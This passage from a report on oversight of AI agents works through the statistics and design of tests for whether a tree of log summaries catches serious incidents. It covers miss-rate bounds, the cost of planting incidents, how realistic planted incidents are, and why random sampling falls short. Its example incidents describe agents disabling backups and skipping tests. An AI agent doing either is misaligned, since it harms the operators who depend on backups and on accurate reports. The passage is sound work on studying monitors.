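After n trials without a miss, the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, so the true rate could still be 3% after 100 clean trials. It takes about 1,200 clean trials to show that a single level loses less than 0.25%, but only about 300 to show that the whole four-level tree loses less than 1%, which is the same standard. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testing the whole tree would then take about 470 trials.

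Each trial requires much less reading than building a new tree, because an incident in log 437 affects only the four summaries above it. The company can reuse the rest of the tree and rewrite those four, which means reading about 130,000 words. Running 1,200 such trials would take about one and a half times as much reading as building the tree once.

Making the planted incidents realistic is harder. Wang and colleagues' test with planted rules is a good model in some ways, because they varied the rules' position and wording and checked their AI judge's decisions against those of another model and a person. But most methods kept a larger share of the real rules in the software records than of the planted ones. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes repeated a real rule while they worked, which gave the summarizer another chance to keep it. An invented line about backups would also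 appear only once, while an agent that had really switched them off might mention it again. A more realistic test would have an agent switch off backups on a test system and use the resulting log.

Planted incidents can also be too easy. If every one contains the word "disabled", the result won't apply to an incident described as "paused the nightly". And if all 1,200 trials use copies of one incident, they show only how well the company handles that incident. If the trials cover 12 kinds of incident equally, each kind gets 100 trials, and even with a perfect result, the miss rate for any one kind could still be 3%. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

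Checking random logs from ordinary work can't replace this. If one log in 1,000 contains a serious incident, a sample of 30 will almost always contain none, so a perfect result would be almost no evidence of how well the tree handles serious incidents. Finding 300 real incidents would mean reading about 300,000 logs, roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Random checks are much better at measuring common errors. A sample of 200 logs would include about 12 with a skipped test and 188 without, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often summarizers mention a skipped test and how often they invent one. The company needs those two rates to correct its count.
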